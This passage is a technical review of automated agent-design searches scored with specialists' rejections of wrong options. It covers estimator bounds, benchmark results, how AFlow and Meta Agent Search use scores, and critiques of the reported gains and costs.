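A standard error describes typical error and relies on an approximation that works best with many labels. Yin and colleagues also derive bounds that hold at any sample size. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat A_{\text{comp}}-A|\le (K-1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

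For the 300 complementary labels in the example and a confidence of 95%, this margin is 23.5 points. The bound therefore guarantees only that the true accuracy lies between about 46% and 94%, while the usual approximation of two standard errors gives roughly 60% to 80%. A second version of the bound uses the observed variance. It is tighter when there are many labels and nearly every answer avoids the rejected option, but slightly looser in this example.

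A Hoeffding bound of 5 points requires 738 ordinary labels, or about 6,600 complementary labels with four options. With 16 options, it requires about 166,000 complementary labels. Few projects could collect that many, so designers will probably rely on standard errors.

The weighted average has bounds too. In the example, at a true accuracy of 70%, one bound is 11.4 points if the designer fixes the weight in advance or estimates it from separate data. If the designer estimates the weight from the same labels, a looser bound of 19.5 points applies.

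All of these guarantees assume a fixed design, chosen without looking at the labels used to estimate its accuracy. They do not carry over to the winner of a search over those same labels, because the search picked it partly for scoring well on them by chance.

### Tests on standard benchmarks

Yin and colleagues checked the estimators on four sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and they used only its ten-option questions. MedQA-USMLE has four-option medical exam questions, and GPQA has four-option graduate-level science questions. They built the fourth set, MATH-MC, by adding wrong options to problems from a mathematics dataset so that each problem had five options.

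The system under test was a single language model, with no search over designs. The model was gpt-5-nano for most sets and GPT-4.1-nano for MATH-MC, because the newer model's output did not suit the method of extracting answers and it got nearly everything right, which left little room to compare estimators. MATH-MC was run both with and without chain-of-thought prompting.

Each run used 300 ordinary labels, or 120 for GPQA. The corrected score was computed first from the same number of complementary labels, then from enough to match the precision of the ordinary ones. According to the ratio formula, matching takes around 950 complementary labels for MedQA-USMLE and 3,400 for MMLU-Pro. The combined estimators used the ordinary labels plus $K-1$ times as many complementary ones. The table gives the average estimate over three runs, in per cent, with the average within-run standard deviation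 in brackets.

| Estimate | MMLU-Pro | MedQA-USMLE | GPQA | MATH-MC | MATH-MC, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 78.3 (2.4) | 92.9 (1.5) | 64.2 (4.4) | 47.6 (2.9) | 84.9 (2.1) |
| Complementary, same number | 77.0 (8.0) | 92.7 (2.7) | 59.2 (9.4) | 48.4 (7.7) | 80.4 (5.0) |
| Complementary, matched precision | 75.7 (2.5) | 90.6 (1.7) | 63.7 (4.3) | 41.1 (2.9) | 81.4 (2.3) |
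| Inverse-variance average | 78.0 (1.8) | 91.9 (1.1) | 65.1 (3.3) | 44.9 (2.4) | 83.9 (1.6) |
| Maximum likelihood | 77.9 (1.8) | 91.7 (1.2) | 65.1 (3.3) | 44.8 (2.4) | 83.7 (1.6) |
| Accuracy on the whole set | 78.0 | 92.7 | 59.5 | 44.2 | 83.9 |

The standard deviations behave as the theory predicts. With equal numbers of labels, the corrected score was more than three times as noisy as ordinary accuracy on the ten-option questions and about twice as noisy on the four-option ones. Adding complementary labels to the ordinary ones reduced the standard deviation on every benchmark.

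The averages are weaker evidence on whether the corrected score is unbiased. On MMLU-Pro, the average from 300 complementary labels is only one point from the accuracy on the whole set, but the three runs behind it had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so the close match was largely luck. The estimates at matched precision missed by 2 to 4 points on all five tests, too low on four and too high on one. Each miss is about one within-run standard deviation, which is unremarkable if the three runs shared many of their questions but a little more than chance should produce if they were fully independent. Nothing in the derivation would explain a bias, though.

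On average across the five tests, the inverse-variance estimate differed from the accuracy on the whole set by 1.4 points, the maximum-likelihood estimate by 1.5, and the estimate from ordinary labels alone by 1.9. On MedQA-USMLE and GPQA, however, the combined estimates had larger errors than the one from ordinary labels. GPQA is small, and Yin and colleagues caution that even the accuracy on all of its questions is uncertain.

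The mix of labels determines how much the choice of weight matters. Experiments on MedQA-USMLE used 300 ordinary labels and between 300 and 6,000 complementary ones. With about 900 complementary labels, the best weight was close to one half, so a plain average did nearly as well. With more than about 1,800, the plain average was clearly noisier because it still gave the ordinary labels half the weight, although the complementary ones were now the better source.

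### Medical abstracts and financial reports

Two other datasets are closer to the intended use because their classes resemble fields of expertise. The classes in Medical Abstracts are disease categories, and in EDINET-Bench the model must assign each Japanese financial report to one of 16 industries. An analyst who covers banks could presumably say that a company is not a bank without knowing which industry it does belong to.

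The method worked well on the medical set. The ordinary labels gave an accuracy estimate of 70.4% (within-run standard deviation 1.0 points), the complementary labels gave 68.8% (1.1), and both combined estimators gave 69.7% (0.7). Judging from the published standard deviations, errors this small required roughly 2,300 ordinary and 9,000 complementary labels.

The financial set has 496 reports, and the standard deviations fit a split into 31 ordinary and 465 complementary labels. The complementary labels alone gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. Random guessing would score about 6%, so the estimate is too noisy to distinguish a useless design from one that gets a third of the reports right. It is this noisy because a design with an accuracy near 11% picks the rejected industry on only about 28 of the 465 reports, and each additional such pick lowers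 the corrected score by 3.2 points.

The 31 ordinary labels gave an accuracy estimate of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Adding the 465 rejections through the inverse-variance average reduced the standard deviation to 6.5 points. By the ratio formula, at an accuracy of 20%, the rejections added as much information as six or seven more ordinary labels. A plain average of the two estimates had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, which is worse than ignoring the rejections. Elimination would have done better than either average. At 8.4 replies per report, 496 replies would settle about 59 reports and give a standard error of 5.2 points.

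Yin and colleagues then enlarged the set to 3,269 reports. The standard deviation fell to 5.9 points for the estimate from complementary labels and to 2.6 for the inverse-variance average, compared with 2.9 for the ordinary labels alone. With this many options and a weak model, most of the useful information still comes from the few questions where a specialist says yes.

Some classes are much more common than others in both datasets. This does not bias the corrected score, because the uniformity condition applies to which wrong option the specialist rejects, not to how often each class is correct.

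No specialist took part in any of these experiments. For the complementary labels, a program used each question's known answer to pick a wrong option at random. On the general benchmarks, it first shuffled the options, so a "class" was just a position in the list. The uniformity condition therefore held by construction, and no label was mistaken. The results are good evidence that the formulas are correct and that the noise is as large as they predict, but they don't show how real specialists would answer. *CLImage* (2025) observes that earlier evaluations of complementary-label methods used only synthetic labels, and describes a protocol for collecting complementary labels for images from human annotators.

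## Running the search with an estimated score

A search has to score twenty or thirty designs and act on the results as it goes. Yin and colleagues ran two searches with complementary labels, Meta Agent Search and AFlow. Meta Agent Search comes from Hu and colleagues' paper on automated design, and many later papers call it ADAS, after the paper's title.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues supply a small framework, under 100 lines of code, that handles routine jobs such as calling the executor model and formatting prompts. The meta agent only has to write one function, which takes a question and returns an answer. The search then goes through these steps:

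1. The archive starts with a library of hand-built designs, such as chain-of-thought, self-consistency and debate.
2. The meta agent reads the whole archive, including the scores, and writes out its reasoning, a name and the code for a new design. Its instructions are to maximise the score by proposing "interestingly new agents".
3. The meta agent reviews its proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive to check that it is new, looks for mistakes and suggests improvements. In the second it checks the code again against a list of common errors.
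4. The design runs on the search set. If the code crashes, the meta agent reads the error message and tries to fix the problem, up to five times.
5. The system adds the design and its score to the archive, however low the score, and goes back to step 2. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, and 30 on their other benchmarks.
6. When the rounds run out, somebody picks a design from the archive.

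In the last step, Yin and colleagues choose the design with the highest score on the search set. Hu and colleagues were less strict in one experiment, which tested whether designs still worked with other executor models. They chose the three designs with the best accuracy on ARC's held-out questions.

Keeping weak designs in the archive can help later. The best design on ARC used an elaborate feedback method for draft answers that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. Those ideas had not scored especially well when they first appeared.

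### AFlow

Zhang and colleagues search a narrower space. They fix the executor model, its temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) and the output format, and search only over the prompts and the code that connects the model calls. AFlow's ready-made steps, called operators, can also write and run code, and a custom operator covers anything else. The operators help but are not essential. Without them, AFlow reached 93.1% on GSM8K and found its own way to combine answers.

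AFlow is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore sequences of moves. Each node of AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is one edit. The standard algorithm walks down from the root to decide where to explore next, whereas AFlow picks a parent (the workflow to revise) directly from a short list. The list holds the best designs so far (three in the paper's pseudocode) and the blank template that the search started from, so the search can always start over if the leading designs can't be improved further.

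If the list has $n$ designs with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, design $i$ becomes the parent with probability

$$P(i)=\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i-s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\alpha(s_j-s_{\max})}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest score on the list. The first term gives every design the same minimum chance. The other term favours high scores, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. The main text of the paper gives $\alpha=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.2$, while the pseudocode has the two values the other way round.

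The meta agent then reads which edits it has already tried on the parent, whether each one raised or lowered the score, and logs of the predicted and expected answers. It then makes a single change to the parent. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the search set, averages the scores, and stores the edit and its result with the parent, so the meta agent can avoid repeating a mistake if the same parent comes up again. In one GSM8K run, for example, it added a review step that changed answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell.

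The search runs for at most 20 rounds, but ends early if the average score of the best designs has not improved for several rounds in a row. It then returns the design with the highest average score.

AFlow also uses scores to choose its search set before the first round. It runs the blank template five times on a fifth of the data and keeps only the questions where the template's score varies a lot.

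| Decision | Role of the score in Meta Agent Search | Role of the score in AFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions to search on | None | Keeps questions on which the template's score varies |
| What the meta agent reads | Score of every design so far | Effect of each earlier edit to the parent, with predicted and expected answers |
| Which design to revise | The meta agent decides, with the scores in view | Weighted random choice |
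| When to stop | None; the number of rounds is fixed | Stops early if the best scores no longer rise |
| Which design to return | Highest score | Highest average score |

### Replacing correct answers with rejections

The designer first has to change the scoring function so that it compares each answer with the option the specialist rejected and computes the raw complementary score $q$. If the designer wants an accuracy estimate, the function also applies the correction $\hat A_{\text{comp}}=(K-1)q-(K-2)$. Meta Agent Search needs few other changes, because its meta agent receives scores rather than individual answers. Yin and colleagues also replaced the expert roles in the debate design with ones that suited their subjects.

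The formula assumes that every answer is one of the $K$ options, so it can mis-score answers that are not on the list. A blank reply is wrong when the scorer has correct answers, but it never matches a rejected option. A broken program that returns nothing would therefore get a raw score and a corrected score of 100%.

The scorer therefore needs a separate rule for invalid answers. The corrected score gives a design 1 for each question where it avoids the rejected option and $-(K-2)$ for each question where it picks that option. Wrong answers average 0, so an invalid answer should count as 0 too. Yin and colleagues' version of AFlow prompts the executor model to put a single letter on the last line, with a warning that the answer will be marked wrong if anything follows the letter.

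AFlow's logs are harder to convert because they set each prediction beside the expected answer, which is no longer available. A log can show at most that the design chose an option a specialist had ruled out. If a design gets 36 of 120 four-option questions wrong, the meta agent would learn of about 12 of those mistakes, without the correct answers. Yin and colleagues' list of changes to AFlow does not mention the logs. Any expected answers left in them would give the meta agent information it is not supposed to have, so anyone who repeats the experiment should check them.

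AFlow's method of choosing questions also works badly with rejections. Suppose the template alternates between the correct option and a wrong one that no specialist has rejected. Its score never varies because it never picks a rejected option, so AFlow drops a question that could have been useful. Yin and colleagues skipped this step and gave AFlow the same search sets as Meta Agent Search, including 120 questions for MATH-MC and 88 for GPQA. They also ran each AFlow design three times instead of five.

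### Why the correction can matter when the ranking stays the same

On a fixed set of designs and labels, the raw and corrected scores always rank the designs the same way, because the corrected score is an increasing linear function of the raw score $q$ ($3q-2$ with four options). The final design is therefore the same with either score. AFlow's early-stopping rule also gives the same result, because it depends only on whether an average has gone up.

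The rankings can differ if the program scores designs on different labels or averages in ordinary labels with a weight that varies by design. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would also make some weak designs tie.

During a search, however, the correction can affect which designs the meta agent writes. In Meta Agent Search, it can do so only through the scores in the archive. If the meta agent reads scores of 90%, 89% and 87%, it may make only minor edits because the task looks nearly solved. If it reads 70%, 67% and 61% for the same designs, it may try something more ambitious. This is a guess, and Yin and colleagues did not test it separately.

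In AFlow the correction also changes the choice of parent, because the formula depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The correction multiplies every gap by $K-1$:

$$\alpha\,(\hat A_i-\hat A_{\max})=\alpha\,(K-1)\,(q_i-q_{\max}).$$

Correcting the scores therefore has exactly the same effect on the choice of parent as multiplying $\alpha$ by $K-1$.

Suppose the list holds three designs, all scored on 100 four-option questions with one rejected option per question. Design A picks the rejected option on 10 questions, B on 11 and C on 13. With scores in percentage points, $\alpha=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the raw gaps of 1 and 3 points give A, B and C exponential weights of 1, 0.67 and 0.30. These add up to 1.97, so A's chance of becoming the parent is $0.2/3+0.8\times 1/1.97$, or 47%. The corrected gaps are 3 and 9 points, so the weights are 1, 0.30 and 0.03, and A's chance rises to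 67%.

| Design | Raw score | Chance of being the parent | Corrected score | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| B | 89% | 34% | 67% | 25% |
| C | 87% | 19% | 61% | 8% |

With the settings in the pseudocode, the correction has a smaller effect, raising A's chance from 39% to 48%. The scale of the scores matters even more. If the program stores them as fractions between 0 and 1, the gaps between them are a hundred times smaller, so every design has close to a one in three chance and the correction makes almost no difference.

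In this example A leads B by a single question, which is no real evidence that A is better. The corrected scores are on the same scale as ordinary accuracy, the scale Zhang and colleagues had in mind when they set $\alpha$, but they are much noisier. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error on 100 questions is 9 points with rejections and 4.6 points with correct answers. An error of 9 points in a design's favour multiplies its exponential weight by about 37. A designer who prefers to read corrected scores can divide $\alpha$ by $K-1$, which makes the search as exploratory as it would be with raw scores.

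Yin and colleagues found that searches with raw and corrected scores often ended at different test accuracies. They attribute this to the variance, which the correction multiplies by $(K-1)^2$. But the correction increases the gaps between designs in the same proportion as the errors, so it does not make the ranking less reliable. The larger variance could affect which parent AFlow chooses. It cannot explain the differences in Meta Agent Search unless the meta agent responds to the scores' values and not only to their ranking. Those differences could also be due to chance, because the meta agent writes different designs each time the search runs.

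### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Averaging several runs of a design reduces the effect of the executor model's randomness but not the error that comes from the labels. Suppose a design always answers "heart disease" for an abstract about epilepsy. Five runs would all count as failures if the protocol happened to ask the cardiologist, but as successes if it happened to ask the oncologist.

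To put this in symbols, let $p_i$ be the probability that the design avoids the rejected option on question $i$, given the randomness of the executor model. For $n$ independently drawn questions and $R$ runs on each, the variance of the raw score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(q)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{R}\right).$$

More runs shrink only the term containing $R$. The other term depends on which questions and rejections ended up in the search set, and only more labelled questions can reduce it.

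How much repeated runs help depends on the design. Suppose two designs both have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on 120 four-option questions, with one rejection per question. The first design always gives the same answer to the same question, and the standard error of its corrected score is 8.2 points after either one run or five. The second always answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest, with a fresh guess each run. Its standard error falls from 8.2 points after one run to 4.7 after five, but more runs can't bring it below 3.4.

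Real designs probably fall somewhere between these two. AFlow sets the temperature to zero for all but one of its executor models, which makes answers vary less and repeated runs less useful. Repeated runs can also give a false sense of precision. AFlow records the standard deviation across the runs, but this measures only the executor model's randomness. A design's score can be almost the same in all five runs and still be 8 points from its true accuracy.

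### How much of the record to show the meta agent

An estimated score influences the search through what the meta agent reads, so it matters whether reading about earlier designs helps. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (Stanford, 2025) tested this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* with three versions of Meta Agent Search. In the first, the meta agent saw every earlier design, as in the original. In the second, it saw only the seven hand-built starting designs and their scores, so it learned nothing from its own attempts. In the third, it saw the seven highest-scoring designs so far.

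GPT-4o wrote the designs and GPT-3.5 executed them. Each search lasted 30 rounds and used correct answers throughout. For three of the benchmarks, El and colleagues used 128 questions for the search and 200 held-out questions. For GPQA they had only 32 search questions, each of which they ran five times, and 160 held-out questions. The table gives the held-out score of the design that did best on the search set, averaged over three runs. DROP tests reading comprehension, MGSM has maths problems in several languages, and MMLU covers many academic subjects.

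| Benchmark | Best starting design | Meta agent sees all designs | Sees only starting designs | Sees the seven best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta agent produced worse designs on average when it saw all the earlier designs than when it saw none of its own, and the typical design was worse too. The fifteen best designs from each search averaged 44.0 on the search set when the meta agent saw all the earlier designs, 51.2 when it saw only the starting designs, and 53.1 when it saw the seven best.

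El and colleagues recommend showing the best designs, but there is little evidence that this works better than showing only the starting designs. On the search set, the winning designs averaged 60.3 when the seven best were shown and 60.0 when only the starting designs were shown. On held-out questions, showing only the starting designs did better, with an average of 55.9 compared with 55.2.

MGSM accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap between showing the meta agent all designs and showing it only the starting ones. Across three runs of each method on that benchmark, the final scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points when the meta agent saw all designs and 7.6 when it saw only the starting ones. This much variation makes the ranking of the three methods uncertain, and it makes chance a more plausible explanation for the differences Yin and colleagues found between raw and corrected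 scores.

In the Meta-Harness experiment, the meta agent produced much better designs when it could read full logs. Those logs added detail about each design, while El and colleagues varied the number of designs, so the two results may not conflict. A long list of code and scores may be hard to learn from, especially for an older model like GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues make a similar criticism of Meta Agent Search, and AFlow's meta agent reads only the history of the parent it is revising.

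These experiments don't show how the three versions would compare with complementary labels. When the prompt shows the seven best designs, they are chosen by score in every round, so a noisy score would sometimes fill the prompt with designs that scored well by luck. If the meta agent sees only the starting designs, errors in the scores of later designs can affect only the final choice. It could also write all its designs before the specialists have labelled any questions, provided the prompt leaves out the starting designs' scores.

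## What gains have been reported

Yin and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search and AFlow with complementary labels on GPQA, MATH-MC and Medical Abstracts. GPQA questions have four options, and those in the other two benchmarks have five. The searches used 88 GPQA questions, leaving 458 for testing, and 120 questions from each of the other benchmarks, leaving 800 in each.

The winning designs were compared with seven hand-built ones: chain-of-thought, self-consistency, Self-Refine, debate, step-back abstraction (the model first works out the principles behind a question), role assignment (it answers as a particular kind of expert) and quality-diversity (it generates varied answers and combines them).

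Yin and colleagues ran each search method with the raw complementary score and with the corrected score, and each time selected the design that did best on the search set. The table shows the accuracy of those designs in per cent.

| Benchmark | Meta Agent Search, raw | Meta Agent Search, corrected | AFlow, raw | AFlow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH-MC | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
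| Medical Abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

The comparison with the hand-built designs uses whichever of the two scores led to the better result. On that basis, both search methods beat the hand-built designs on all three benchmarks.

Reporting the better of the two variants' results favours the searches. The search-set scores can't show which variant is better, because the corrected score is never higher than the raw one for the same answers. So the reported variant was probably chosen by its accuracy on the test questions. If the two variants were equally good and final accuracy varied between searches with a standard deviation of 4 points, the better of two results would on average be 2.3 points above the mean.

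Averaging the two variants avoids this problem. Meta Agent Search then gets 44.8% on GPQA, 86.2% on MATH-MC and 64.7% on Medical Abstracts, while AFlow gets 47.2%, 86.7% and 68.7%.

In the benchmark tests described earlier, GPT-4.1-nano with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt scored 83.9% on MATH-MC, which provides a rough baseline for the gains. Yin and colleagues do not specify whether the searches used the same executor model. If they did, the four results in the table would be gains of 0.3 to 4.2 points, or 2.5 on average, a real but modest improvement over the simplest baseline.

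The executor model is very unlikely to have been gpt-5-nano with the settings used in the other experiments. With those settings and no agent system, gpt-5-nano answered 59.5% of all 546 GPQA questions correctly. Even if it got all 88 search questions right, it would have scored about 52% on the other 458, well above the best design the search found. It also got about 70% on Medical Abstracts, slightly more than either winning design there. For these two tasks, switching to a better small model may have raised scores more than the search did.

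### Does variance explain the raw and corrected results?

Meta Agent Search found better designs with the raw score than with the corrected score on GPQA and MATH-MC, but not on Medical Abstracts, where the corrected score led to a better design. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the variance added by the correction, which they think does harm when the signal is weak, as on GPQA, and matters less when the signal is strong.

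The correction multiplies real differences and noise by the same factor, though. Suppose two classifiers of medical abstracts have accuracies around 68%, with one 5 points higher than the other. With five options, the better one's expected lead in raw score is 1.25 points, and the standard error of each raw score on 120 abstracts is about 2.5 points. After the correction, the lead is 5 points and the standard error is 9.9, so the lead is still about half a standard error.

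The results also don't fit the prediction that a strong signal protects against the extra noise. MATH-MC and Medical Abstracts both have five options, so the correction is identical. Judging by test accuracy, the designs avoid the rejected option about 97% of the time on MATH-MC and about 92% on Medical Abstracts. By that prediction, MATH-MC should be safer. But with Meta Agent Search, the corrected score went with a loss of 3.9 points on MATH-MC and a gain of 6.2 on Medical Abstracts.

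AFlow's results also fit the explanation poorly. The correction directly changes how AFlow picks the next parent, yet its results changed by at most 0.4 points. On GPQA, the results with and without the correction were identical, possibly because both searches returned the same design.

Luck in the search seems a better explanation. El and colleagues' repeated runs suggest how much luck to expect, although they scored designs against correct answers and used older models. When the meta agent saw all earlier designs, as in the original method, the standard deviations across three runs were 3.2 points on DROP, 4.8 on MGSM, 4.2 on MMLU and 2.7 on GPQA. Two searches that each vary this much would typically differ by about 5.4 points, which is close to the typical size of the three gaps for Meta Agent Search (4.8, 3.9 and 6.2 points), 5.1.

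This estimate is rough. El and colleagues tested on 200 questions or fewer, which adds noise that Yin and colleagues' larger test sets would reduce. On the other hand, choosing a winner by rejections is less reliable than choosing one by correct answers.

The two winning designs probably do differ in accuracy on Medical Abstracts, since the standard error of the 6.2-point gap is at most about 2.4 points, and the choice of test abstracts alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large. This is evidence only about those two designs, and another pair of searches might have produced the opposite result. El and colleagues list several reasons why searches diverge, including randomness in what the meta agent writes and in the scores it receives, which can affect even searches with the same settings.

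Yin and colleagues do not say how many searches they ran for each figure. The standard deviation between searches is 3.8 points, so detecting a 5-point difference between raw and corrected scores would take about nine searches with each score (for 80% power at the 5% significance level). The corrected score may change what the meta agent writes, but these results are weak evidence that it does.

### The two medical designs

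Meta Agent Search's winner, which Yin and colleagues call the "Principled Medical Abstract Classifier", is the program described earlier that lists the medical principles in an abstract and then classifies from the list. AFlow's winner is the one that writes a review and combines several answers based on it. A mistake in the review could affect all of the answers, and a vote would not remove it.

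Yin and colleagues argue that structures like these do not appear in the established baselines, and that complementary labels therefore shaped how the agents work as well as how accurate they are. This seems too strong, because step-back abstraction, one of their seven baselines, also has the model state the principles before it answers. Hu and colleagues put their baselines in the archive at the start of a search, so the meta agent was probably given a very similar design before it wrote the winner. AFlow's ready-made operators also include reviewing and combining answers.

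The rejections may still have helped the search choose between such designs. Running the same searches with random scores would test whether the rejections also influenced the structure, by showing whether list-then-classify and review-then-combine still appear.

### Comparisons that are missing

Yin and colleagues report no search with ordinary labels, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by using the weaker feedback. Rejections would look like an excellent substitute if a search with correct answers on the same 120 abstracts also ended near 68%, but a poor one if it reached 75%.

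A comparison at equal expert effort would be even more useful for planning a project. With five options, one specialist reply in five is a yes, so collecting 120 rejections takes about 150 replies. If the specialist were asked about each abstract until its answer was known, the same 150 replies would settle about 54 abstracts. For a design with 68% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 6.3 percentage points with the 54 settled abstracts and 9.9 with the 120 rejections. Adding the 30 yes answers to the rejections would reduce the 9.9 points to about 6.5. Yin and colleagues used only the rejections in their searches, which leaves out over half of the information their protocol would provide.

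The paper also has no baseline matched for computation. The winning medical designs call the executor model more often than a plain chain-of-thought prompt does, so some of the gain could come from the extra calls. The comparison with self-consistency and debate is fairer because they also use several calls, but the paper does not report matching the number of calls to that of the winning designs.

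Nobody yet knows how the search behaves with real specialists instead of simulated ones, or whether designs found with small 2025 models would help stronger models. No replication or follow-up of these searches appears to have been published. Yin and colleagues have released their code, which should make either easier, though OpenAI may have updated or retired the models since.

### Earlier gains with correct answers

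The first reports of automated design, which all scored designs against correct answers, described much larger gains. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write designs and GPT-3.5 to execute them, and compared the results with the same seven hand-built designs that Yin and colleagues later used. El and colleagues followed the same method in the searches where the meta agent saw every earlier design. The table shows the test scores from Hu and colleagues' experiment and the gain in each. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except on DROP, which uses F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

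| Benchmark | Best hand-built design (Hu) | Meta Agent Search (Hu) | Gain (Hu) | Gain (El) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 79.4 | 13.6 | 7.1 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 53.4 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 69.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 34.6 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Average | 50.6 | 59.3 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

El and colleagues obtained a little over a third of the average gain that Hu and colleagues originally reported. On MGSM, their searches reached 41.2%, compared with 53.4% in the original. Different model versions or samples of questions may account for some of the gap. The original figure may also come from an unusually good search. Hu and colleagues' confidence intervals, about 3.5 points either way on MGSM, come from resampling the test results for one design, so they don't include variation between searches.

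The gains also varied by benchmark. On MMLU and GPQA, where Hu and colleagues report intervals of about 3.2 points either way, the advantage over the best hand-built design is not clearly different from zero. A method that rewrites only the prompt came within 2.0 points of the full search on MMLU and 1.7 on GPQA, but was 10.3 points behind on DROP and 22.8 behind on MGSM.

Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the MMLU and GPQA questions. On reading and maths, it probably had enough knowledge but made reading or calculation errors, which a better program can catch. If they are right, better programs would help less on the tasks that need weak expert feedback, because those are hard specialist tasks where the model is likely to lack knowledge. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to diminish as models improve.

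Some of the gains carried over to other tasks and models. A design found on MGSM scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-built design. With Claude Sonnet, the best of the designs found on ARC using GPT-3.5 scored 48.3%, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-built design. Outside maths, the three designs transferred from MGSM did better than every hand-built design on DROP. On MMLU they scored between 62.4% and 67.0%, which is not a clear improvement on the best hand-built design's 65.9%.

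AFlow came a few months later. Zhang and colleagues reported that it outperformed every hand-built and automated method they tried, including Meta Agent Search, on all six benchmarks, which cover question answering, coding and maths. They attributed Meta Agent Search's weaker results to its inefficiency at finding good workflows in a limited number of rounds. AFlow's lead in the averaged complementary-label results is consistent with this explanation, but it is weak support because so few searches were run.

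A search also discards most of the designs it produces. El and colleagues measured the share of search questions that at least one of the 90 designs from three runs answered correctly. On MGSM, this was 95% when the meta agent saw only the starting designs, while the best single design averaged 56% on the same questions. A system that picked a correct design for each question whenever there was one could therefore do far better than any single design. But picking it usually requires knowing the correct answer, and El and colleagues found that the designs tended to succeed on the same questions, which limits how much a simple combination could add.

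### When a search pays for itself

A better design may still not be worth its cost. El and colleagues compared the cost per correct answer of designed and hand-built agents. Let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, including both writing and testing the designs. Let $c$ be the cost of running the winning design on one question and $a$ its accuracy. After $n$ questions, each correct answer has cost

$$\frac{C_0+nc}{na}.$$

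A hand-built design has no search cost, so each of its correct answers costs $c_b/a_b$, where $c_b$ and $a_b$ are its cost per question and its accuracy. The two are equal at

$$n^*=\frac{C_0}{a\,c_b/a_b-c}.$$

However much it is used, the designed agent can break even only if it costs less per correct answer than the baseline, excluding the cost of the search ($c/a<c_b/a_b$). For example, a design that raises accuracy from 60% to 66% gives 10% more correct answers, so it can break even only if it costs less than 10% more to run.

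In El and colleagues' experiments, the search paid for itself only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions on each, and only when the meta agent was shown just the starting designs. That version produced the cheapest agents on average. The version that showed the meta agent every earlier design produced the most expensive agents, and its search also cost more because the prompt grew each round.

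On MGSM and GPQA, the search never recovered its cost. On MGSM, the version that saw only the starting designs raised held-out accuracy from 38.4% to 51.8%, or about 35% more correct answers. But its winning designs presumably cost over 35% more to run, which would make each correct answer more expensive.

The figure of 15,000 depends on the prices of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 at the time. The measure treats a wrong answer as only a wasted call, which makes sense if someone can check the answers and discard the bad ones. El and colleagues say their analysis best fits domains with strong verifiers. Where experts can only rule out options, users may act on wrong answers without noticing, and the harm could be much greater than the price of a model call.

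A designer in that position could put a dollar value on each error avoided. Suppose a search costs \$300, including the specialists' time, and yields a design that is 3 points more accurate and no more expensive to run. The search pays for itself after 10,000 questions if avoiding an error is worth \$1, or after 100 questions if it is worth \$100. Specialists' time is expensive and belongs in $C_0$, but El and colleagues include only the cost of writing and testing designs. If expert labels doubled $C_0$, the break-even point on DROP and MMLU would move from 15,000 questions to 30,000.

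## How much of the winner's score is luck

A designer needs to know how accurate the winning design is to judge whether a search is worth running. The winner's score on the search set is usually too high because the search tends to pick a design whose score was raised by luck, even if each design's score is right on average. This bias is called the winner's curse.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. With three equally good options and independent errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error.

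The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the best one then often scores highest because it is better, not because it was lucky. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* that paper gives an average error of 0.54 standard deviations when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart in true value, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of picking the best of the three options is 33% when they are equal, 73% when they are one standard deviation apart and 98% when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse is more persistent than it first appeared.

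### Shared and separate errors

Designs in a search usually run on the same items, so they share some of their luck. If the search set happens to contain many easy abstracts, every design's score goes up, but this doesn't affect which one wins. Only errors that differ between designs can change the winner.

Hu and Tang build this into a model of one round of a search. The meta agent proposes $m$ changes to the current design, and the loop scores all of them on the same items. Let $g_j$ be the true gain of candidate $j$ over the current design. The measured gain is

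$$\hat g_j=g_j+u+v_j,$$

where $u$ is an error that all the candidates share and $v_j$ is candidate $j$'s own error. The shared error includes any luck in the current design's score, because the loop measures every gain against that score.

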